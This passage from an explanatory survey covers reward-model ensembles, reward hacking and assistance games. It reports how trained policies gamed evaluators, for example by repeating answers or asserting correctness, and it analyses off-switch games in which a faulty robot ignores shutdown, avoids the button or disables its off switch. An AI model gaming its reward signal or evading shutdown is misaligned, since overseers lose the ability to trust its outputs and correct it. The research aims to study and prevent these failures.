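For normal errors, $v$ is the variance of the mean's error. In the example with $\rho = 0.6$ and 16 candidates, the bound is 2.35 for a single model, 1.94 for five and 1.82 for an unlimited number. With five models, about 59 candidates can be searched before the bound reaches 2.35, and with an unlimited number, about 100. The ensemble therefore delays the inflation but doesn't stop it, and nearly all chatbot training involves far more search than that.

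The assumption about large errors is strict. Suppose the ensemble overrates one response in 10,000 by 20 points and makes no other mistakes. The error variance is only 0.04, but the sub-Gaussian condition requires a $v$ of about 22. An engineer who estimated the variance from ordinary responses and used it as $v$ would get a bound of 0.6 for 100 candidates and 0.9 for 10,000. In the larger search, the system would more likely than not find a response that the ensemble overrates by 20 points.

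The errors must also average to zero over the candidates that the search draws from. When the search reacts to earlier scores, this condition and the one on large errors must hold at every step, whatever the search has found so far. Afrin and Shihab say these conditions can fail when a policy trains against the ensemble, which is how developers most often use reward models.

When the assumptions hold, the bounds are conservative. In simulations with normal errors and 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and $K$, the average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality was at most 12% of its bound.

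### Checks from outside the ensemble

An outside measurement of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, can make the reward models' shared error look larger than it is. Suppose engineers estimate each model's error by subtracting the anchor from its score. If the anchor is wrong by $\eta$, with variance $\tau^2$, then $-\eta$ enters every model's estimated error and looks exactly like an error the models share. If the shared error has a true variance of 0.68 and $\tau^2$ is 0.5, the engineers would measure a variance of 1.18.

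Two anchors can solve this if their errors are unrelated. The engineers compute the models' errors against each anchor separately, then take the covariance between the two sets. Each anchor's noise appears in only one set, so it doesn't contribute to the covariance, leaving the true 0.68.

In simulations this worked almost perfectly, but two suitable anchors are harder to find in practice. When Afrin and Shihab compared the rankings of two evaluators from different model families, the correlation was 0.42 on grade-school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one anchor would tend to mark an answer down if the other marked it up.

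For maths, a program can check the final answer, so one of the anchors can be exact. Afrin and Shihab used this to test a guarantee that doesn't need the sub-Gaussian assumption, only scores within a known range. The guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful, because the allowance for having only 80 pairs of answers was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. They estimated that a useful guarantee would need around 100,000 pairs.

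A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of the same 120 maths problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing answers by the average score of five evaluators gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single evaluators did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble reduced overstatement much more clearly than it improved the choice of answer. The model that wrote the answers was weak, so these results may not hold for stronger ones.

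### Reward models from different pretraining runs

How much error the members of an ensemble share depends on what makes them differ. The cleanest evidence on this is still an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, although it dates from 2023 and its largest models had only 3 billion parameters. It used 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs, and all were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons.

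Optimisation revealed differences between the reward models. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summary 2.63, and models from different pretraining runs gave it 2.35. A random summary scored 0.67. Comparing models that shared pretraining therefore revealed a little under half as much overstatement as comparing models from different pretraining runs. Any error common to all five pretraining runs would raise all three models' scores for the chosen summary, so this comparison can't detect it.

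Ensembles of five reward models followed the same pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues had a larger reward model compare each chosen summary with one from the original policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. Those chosen by five models from one pretraining run won 87.3%, and those chosen by five models from different runs won 90%.

Reinforcement learning optimised the policy further and made the differences larger. The table shows the average quality of responses on the dialogue task, as scored by the larger reward model, for policies trained against the smallest reward models. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from the original policy, and a smaller value allows stronger optimisation.

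| $\lambda$ | Single reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

All three columns fall at the end, so even the best ensemble only delayed the decline here. With larger reward models, the ensembles from different runs showed no decline over the range tested.

These figures may overstate how well all the methods work, because the larger reward model used to evaluate them was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones and probably shares some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated the methods with a general language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons. The ensembles still beat single models in this second evaluation, but it showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first had.

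They then looked for habits that the policies had picked up in training, and found five that no ensemble prevented:

- On the dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the raters' data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% were.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
- On a third task, summaries that had to agree with their source became much shorter, which leaves less to get wrong.
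- Those summaries also left out most numbers, for what is probably the same reason.

The list habit is the most instructive. Lists were equally common among the responses that raters preferred and those they rejected, so the raters don't seem to have favoured lists in general. Yet policies trained separately against three of the five ensemble members also ended up using lists in around 50% of their responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that optimisation moves the policy far from that boundary, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

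Earlier in 2023, Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, finding ensembles effective against reward hacking in a simulation where a stand-in for the true reward produced the preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues measured the trade-off between reward and divergence during training. Synthetic labels also lack the biases of human raters, which removes one likely source of shared error. The two results are compatible if ensembles reduce errors that the reward models don't share and the simulation contained mostly errors of that kind.

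In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's disagreement to decide which comparisons to send to raters, a technique called active learning. It did no better than choosing comparisons at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' errors. They suspected this was because all the members started from the same pretrained model, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found later.

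### A panel that failed together

If different pretraining helps, an ensemble of models from different companies should help more. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested this with evaluators not trained on preference data. The model being trained writes a solution to a maths problem, and an evaluator is given that solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to "Yes".

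At first, a model with 4 billion parameters that evaluated its own solutions improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained on the true answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training well beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model now wrote solutions that repeated the final answer over and over, or that included the assurance that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

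They then replaced the single evaluator with a panel of four: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model had found formulaic solutions that most of the panel accepted. The panel was small, its members were small models, and one of them was the model being trained, so a stronger panel might take longer to fail. Still, the experiment shows that models pretrained by different companies don't necessarily make different errors.

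A few outside checks helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and showed it the true answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

One possible reason that 1% is enough is the logarithm in the reward. Suppose a trick raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 on an unchecked problem, which raises the reward by about 0.095. On a checked problem, the evaluator can see that the answer is wrong, and the probability might fall to one in 100,000, which lowers the reward by about 11.5. Even if only 1 in 100 problems is checked, that loss outweighs the gain. The model in training also can't tell which problems are checked. This protection requires questions with known answers, so it is harder to provide for advice or essays.

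### Bayesian and other uncertainty-aware reward models

Training several complete reward models is expensive, and researchers have proposed many cheaper ways to attach an uncertainty to a reward. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of them:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of one shared language model
- an ensemble of light modifications to all the layers of one language model
- one model with parts of it switched off at random, several times over
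- a Bayesian linear model on top of one language model

The Bayesian version is the simplest to analyse. The language model turns each prompt and response into a list of features $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with a normal prior on the weights. The reward's standard deviation is then approximately

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \kappa I$$

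where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the preferred and the rejected response in comparison $i$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the prior. Take a single feature with $\kappa = 1$. If the two responses never differed in it, then $H = 1$, and a response with a value of 5 has an uncertainty of 5. If they differed by 1 in 99 comparisons, then $H = 100$ and the uncertainty is 0.5.

This behaviour is sensible when the only problem is a lack of data. But swapping the preferred and rejected responses in any comparison leaves $H$ unchanged, so $u$ depends on how often the raters compared a feature, not on which response they preferred. Comparisons by biased raters therefore reduce the uncertainty as much as the same number by good raters.

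*RewardUQ* trains all four kinds on three sets of human and AI preferences, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tests them on a separate benchmark. Each method gives a response a range of plausible rewards. If the ranges of two responses don't overlap, the prediction of which is better counts as confident. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

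The Bayesian linear model scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small networks on one of the training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and starting from one already tuned to predict preferences helped a lot. Scores improved less and less as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in the larger models.

The comparison deliberately leaves out optimisation, so it doesn't show which method would best resist reward hacking. All four methods also start from a single pretrained model, and in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles built this way were weaker than those whose members were pretrained separately.

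### Penalties for disagreement

Instead of averaging the scores, a developer can be pessimistic and subtract some multiple of the spread, or use the lowest score. Consider three responses, each scored by five reward models:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.7, 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Fools one model | 8, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
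| Fools all five | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The mean ranks the good response last. Both pessimistic rules rank it above the response that one model overrates, but not above the response that all five overrate.

In the experiments, pessimism has made little difference. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models from different pretraining runs to select the best of 64 summaries, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1% for the smallest models and lowered it from 90% to 89.5% for the largest. Under the hardest reinforcement learning in the table above, the penalty raised quality from 0.04 to 0.24 for the ensemble with shared pretraining, but cut it from 1.22 to 0.64 for the one with different pretraining. In Afrin and Shihab's maths test, both pessimistic rules picked a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems, against 10% for the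 plain mean, a difference that chance could easily explain.

If the errors of an ensemble's reward models are normally distributed with equal variances and equal correlations, the spread of a response's scores is independent of the error in their mean. A response with a large spread is no more likely to be overrated than one with a small spread, so penalising the spread only adds noise to the choice. Penalising it can help when errors are lopsided, as when a response fools only one model, or when the models are much less reliable on some kinds of response than on others.

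### Penalties for novelty

Another form of pessimism lowers the reward of anything unlike the training data, whether or not the models disagree. For agents that learn from a fixed record of behaviour, conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) lowers the estimated value of actions that the record doesn't support. For reward models, subtracting a multiple of the Bayesian $u(z)$ has a similar effect, because $u(z)$ is large when a response has features that the raters rarely compared.

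A novelty penalty could catch some shared errors that disagreement misses. For example, it would probably lower the scores of summaries twice as long as those in the training data, because each one is unusual, even if all five reward models scored them equally highly. But a penalty on individual responses would miss a change in how often the policy wrote lists, because about 8% of the training responses were lists and so no single list is novel. A penalty on the policy's overall departure from its starting point, such as KL divergence, could capture that change.

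Novelty penalties also penalise improvements. If a policy finds a better explanation than any in the data, that explanation looks as unfamiliar as a new way of exploiting the reward model. The right size for the penalty depends on how often unfamiliar responses are good, and the old comparisons contain no information about that.

### When measured uncertainty stands in for misspecification

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the assumption behind such penalties explicit. The method, published in April 2026, scores an action by

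$$\frac{\mu}{1 + a\,\sigma_m + b\,\sigma_h}$$

where $\mu$ is the average value estimate of an ensemble, $\sigma_m$ is the ensemble's disagreement, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human annotators about the reward, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The justification is an assumed bound on the difference between the proxy reward $\hat R$ and the true reward $R^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat R - R^*| \leq f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$$

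with $f$ increasing in both arguments.

The bound limits the error, which the scores can't reveal. When the models agree and the annotators agree, the error is at most $f(0, 0)$ under this bound. If $f(0,0)$ is small, the assumption rules out large shared errors, and the lists and the late collapse of the panel are evidence against the assumption. If $f(0,0)$ is large enough to cover those errors, the assumption may be true, but then agreement is no evidence that the reward is right.

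Another weakness is that all the ensemble's members learn the value of actions from the same proxy reward. If the proxy gives a high reward for a harmful action and the agent takes that action often, the members learn its high proxy value accurately, and the ensemble's part of the uncertainty, $\sigma_m$, shrinks. The method then depends on the annotators disagreeing about the actions that the proxy rewards wrongly.

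In Singha's main experiments, an agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and trap squares that give a smaller, misleading reward. On the largest grid, an ordinary learning agent visited the traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, and the new method cut this to 274. However, the three annotators were simulated, so the experiment's design determined where they disagreed. The new agent's average reward was only 1.23, so it may have avoided the traps without often reaching the 10-point goal.

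Dividing by the uncertainty raises the score of an action whose average estimate is negative. If $a\sigma_m + b\sigma_h = 1$, an action with an average estimate of −10 gets a score of −5 and ranks above an action known to be worth −6. The method therefore needs values that are never negative. A reward model trained on comparisons also has no natural zero. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the model's predictions, but it can change which response ranks highest under this formula. Subtracting a multiple of the spread avoids both problems.

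### A claim that caution can backfire

In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (June 2026) argue that one kind of caution makes reward hacking worse. The caution they study is a high setting of $\beta$ in direct preference optimisation, not a penalty on uncertainty. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and a higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters at three values of $\beta$, then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models, using accuracy on maths problems as the true reward. Their measure of damage rose from 31.1 at the lowest $\beta$ to 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

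The study is very small. It uses one family of models and reports no repeated runs. The perfect rank correlation emphasised in the paper is weak evidence, because three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six.

The measure of damage is also fragile. It divides the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up only the positive differences. But most differences were negative, which by this definition means that the true reward had grown more than the proxy. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, they reached about −3 million. A true accuracy that started at zero would explain this, since the formula would then divide later accuracies by roughly a ten-millionth.

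Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied. Their measurements hardly support this, since the policies' entropy, a measure of that variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. The proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with $\beta$, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to establish. Because $\beta$ also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage of training, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

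They observed that as $\beta$ rose, the responses came closer to the reward models' training data, but the disagreement among the three reward models grew from 1.80 to 2.09. This deserves a larger test because, if the pattern is real, a penalty on novelty and a penalty on disagreement would rank the three policies in opposite orders.

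## Treating the stated reward as evidence about the intended one

Engineers need information from outside a reward ensemble to find an error that all its members share. One source is how designers wrote the reward. They usually write it for particular situations and adjust it until the system behaves well in them. The reward they settle on is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations, but much weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere.

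Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The robot treats the written reward as an observation, infers which true rewards would have led a competent designer to write it, and plans cautiously where those rewards differ.

### Inverting the designer's choice

Suppose Alice wants a robot to walk to a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The method describes a route $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and assumes that the reward of the route is a weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Alice has true weights $w^*$ in mind, considers how the robot will behave in a training environment $\tilde M$, and writes down proxy weights $\tilde w$. The probability that she writes a particular proxy is

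$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ gives the probability of each route when the robot optimises the proxy in training, and the expectation is the average true reward of those routes. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably Alice picks a good proxy, just as in the Boltzmann model it measures how reliably a person picks the best action.

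The robot starts from a prior $P(w)$ and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi_v)\, dv$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list of the routes that Alice's proxy produces, and $\tilde\phi_v$ is the same list for another proxy $v$ that she could have written. To compute $\tilde Z$ exactly, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use either a random sample of proxies or an approximation that treats the routes as if Alice had demonstrated them herself.

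Suppose there are two routes, a dirt path of four steps and a short cut of two steps over grass, and each step has a reward of −1. Alice chooses between two proxies, one for each route, and writes the one for the dirt path. If she minds grass, with an extra reward of −2 for each grass cell, the dirt path has a total reward of −4 and the short cut −6. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that she writes the dirt-path proxy is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4} + e^{-6}) \approx 0.88$. If she doesn't mind grass, the short cut has a total reward of −2 and the probability is 0.12. A robot that starts with equal priors therefore assigns 88% probability to her minding grass.

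This training environment has no lava, so the lava weight multiplies zero on both routes and keeps its prior, like the weight on a dead pixel. Rewards that penalise lava therefore remain possible, as do those that give it no weight. Unlike the uncertainty about the pixel, this uncertainty is useful, because lava may matter a great deal.

The method also discards some information, because the numbers Alice wrote affect the posterior only through the behaviour they caused in training. If she had thought ahead and given lava a weight of −5, the robot would ignore that number too.

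### Planning around lava

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still walk through it. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses one lava cell and otherwise scores 0, while a detour avoids lava and scores −3. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route, just as it would if it took a proxy with no lava penalty literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample a set of rewards from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst-case score. The worst case is −10 for the direct route and −3 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

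The same rule would steer the robot around a pot of gold it had never seen before, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. With a less symmetrical prior, such as a lava weight of −10 or 0 with equal probability, the robot would take the detour simply by maximising expected reward, just as the cleaning robot avoided wasting bleach. Alice's proxy contains no evidence about lava, so in both versions the caution comes from an assumption about unfamiliar things.

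A worst-case rule also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward can change which option has the best worst case. In preliminary tests, measuring each reward relative to the average features of the training routes worked best. A very uncertain robot then tries to reproduce what it would have encountered in training.

The main experiments took place in Lavaland, a grid world whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered lava under four conditions:

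- The robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but lava never appeared in training.
- Two sensors identified the terrain and always agreed in training. In testing, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- The robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The simulated designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target terrain.
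- The robot received the same kind of numbers, but a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the labels.

A robot using inverse reward design with worst-case planning clearly outperformed one that took the proxy literally. It avoided lava reliably when it had simple indicators, and did about as well with the raw numbers. With two sensors, it preferred a target on which both agreed. An agent unsure whether its goal is "get the coin" or "go right" might behave the same way in CoinRun. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which had no label for lava and so was likely to label some lava cells as the target.

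The method still needs a set of candidate rewards that contains the true one or something close to it. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. The formula for Alice's choice allows for random mistakes but not consistent bias. The robot also has to know which environment she designed the proxy for.

### Asking about rewards the designer would reject

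A finished proxy reward shows which behaviour the designer likes best in training, but little about how she ranks the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, her assistant correctly picks a nonstop flight for $7, so she leaves the reward alone and doesn't notice that it has no penalty for overnight flights.

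Their method asks Alice to compare two reward functions, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. She would rather have the $7 flight than either of these, but she prefers the $8 flight to the $6 one, which shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. The system chooses the question that should give the most information about the true reward, then updates its posterior with the formula above.

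In tests with simulated people, as few as five answers to small questions of this kind prepared the system for new environments better than the original method did. But when the true reward depended on combinations of features and the system assumed a simple weighted sum, it became confident and still chose badly. The questions also can't determine the value of lava when the training environment contains none, because changing the lava weight doesn't change behaviour there.

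*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) deals with this by collecting environments while the robot is in use and asking a person about them in batches. In a simulated grid world where each batch brought new features, the system needed about 40 belief updates to perform optimally, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. The robot plans cautiously until it has learned about a new feature. Some cautious planners stayed near the starting point instead of going to the goal, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". The simulated person answered using the true reward function, which a real person couldn't consult.

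### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, the machine keeps learning about the reward while it works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) helped introduce the idea. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and only the person knows $\theta$. The machine's reward is the true reward, not the person's approval, so the machine gains nothing by fooling the person and has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections.

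*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. An infallible person would allow the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, waiting is worth

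$$0.6(1 - e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e$$

The robot should therefore wait as long as the person errs less than 40% of the time. In general, if the plan is good with probability $p$ and the person errs with probability $e$, acting is worth $2p - 1$ and waiting is worth $p - e$. When $p$ is above one half, waiting is better if $e < 1 - p$, meaning the person is less likely to err than the plan is to be bad.

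| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Error rate below which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | $0.60 - e$ | 40% |
| 90% | 0.80 | $0.90 - e$ | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | $0.99 - e$ | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The person's decision is valuable because it carries information about the plan. If the robot instead treated the person's decision as a coin flip, waiting would be worth only 0.1 in the first row, and the robot would act.

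When the robot's belief about the plan's value $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows a plan of value $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A steep slope means that the person is good at telling better plans from worse ones. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if something unrelated to the plan, such as lightning, overruled it just as often. A self-driving car with a toddler on board has little doubt that it should drive to preschool, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so $\Delta$ is negative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and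 kinds of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Designers can't get a safe and useful robot simply by making it more uncertain. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing which plan to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

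### Wrong rewards and wrong models of the person

The robot's willingness to wait depends on its estimate of $p$, which may be wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns a person's reward from a series of orders and can disobey them. If its model is right and the person sometimes errs, the robot does better than one that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only orders to take the best action.

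The results changed when the simulated robot had the wrong list of features. With irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. With missing features, it obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A variation on one of the paper's examples shows why. Suppose the robot knows two features, and three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. No weights on these features make the middle action better than both others. If the person orders the middle action because of a third feature the robot can't observe, the robot won't learn to prefer that action, however often she repeats the order.

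Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes can be less serious. A robot that uses the single best-fitting set of weights takes the same actions whatever noise level it assumes, because a different noise level only multiplies all the weights by a constant. If the robot averages over the posterior instead, its actions can change, because the assumed noise level affects how much the orders count against the prior.

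Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had come first. A robot with the right features and the best-fitting weights nearly always would have. If the robot often fails the check, it continues to obey. This improved its results when features were missing, without worsening them otherwise.

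Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a programming error in the reward function. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. With 10% probability, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders, and ignores a shutdown command because it expects to gain by continuing. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and $\theta$ is 1, so the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases can raise the average by at most 1.9, so it is negative whatever the person does.

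The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$ but certain that the risky action is better. In the off-switch game this corresponds to $p = 1$, where the robot never waits for a person who might make a mistake. The theorems about deference don't apply because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct.

Carey finds that programming the robot to obey shutdown commands directly can raise the average result to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the button works, it will. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes non-faulty robots shut down too. A shutdown reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have received after reaching the button fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight gain.

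Carey also describes a robot that passes Milli and colleagues' test but still fails. Its software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, so it predicts the person's orders perfectly and then always performs the bad one. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system has serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or bypass it.

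A robot may also fail to respond because it misunderstands why people act as they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants shape A or shape B. To build A, the next block must go on the side. To build B, it can go on the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, so someone who wants B would choose either place with equal probability. If the robot's prior for A is $b$ and the person puts the block on the side, its posterior is

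$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)/2} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.3$ this is only 0.46, so the robot completes B. If the person puts the block on top, the robot also completes B. When the prior for A is below one third, a person who wants A can't get it, however rational the robot assumes people to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person chooses actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have shown this by putting the block on top, so a block on the side indicates A. They prove that for a certain class of games this reasoning identifies the goal in one step, whatever the robot's prior. But a person who wanted B and put the block on the side without thinking about the robot would probably get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this concern, and reply that people gain more control over a robot that responds strongly to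 their actions.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Even a robot with the right model eventually stops deferring. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this as an objection, which *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites as the "problem of fully updated deference". If a system accepts correction only because it expects to learn from it, it will stop accepting correction once it expects to learn nothing more. The robot in the bottom row of the table is close to this point. It is 99% sure of its plan and no longer waits for a person who errs 2% of the time.

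Two papers co-authored by Stuart Russell offer a partial answer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that when the person can make mistakes, the robot's incentive to wait disappears as its uncertainty falls to zero. They add that a robot that knows the person's preferences exactly may still lack a fact about the world that the person has, so the off switch is still useful. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues think it is good for obedience to decline when the robot's model is right, because the robot then serves the person better than it would by following her orders. They want robots to err on the side of obedience until designers can rely on the model.

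This answers the objection only for robots whose posterior is accurate. A posterior can become narrow around a false answer, as happened to the learner that watched Alice put off her task for six days. Such a robot stops deferring when it most needs correction, and it can't tell whether it has learned the truth.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, find out for itself whether the plan is good, and then decide whether to carry it out. In the 60% example, if finding out reduces the payoff by $c$, this would be worth $0.6 - c$, while waiting for the person is worth $0.6 - e$. The robot would therefore disable the switch whenever $c$ is less than $e$.

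### Assistance games with many possible goals

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn later. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions and no longer required the person to be perfectly rational. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) went much further, with an assistant that helps people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Its game has over $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

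The person can see a plan of the house but the assistant can't. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses about the house were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search possible sequences of moves.

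The assistant also needed a realistic model of the person to train with. Simulated people who simply maximised the reward built faster than real players and were poor predictors of what those players did. Models trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning. The table gives results with one of these simulated people, on houses that the assistant hadn't seen in training:

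| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. When AssistanceZero built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

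This is good evidence that computation need not limit assistance games to toy problems. It doesn't show what happens when the space of rewards is wrong, since every goal was an arrangement of blocks and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with one trained on human preferences, as chatbots usually are, because that method is hard to apply to this game.

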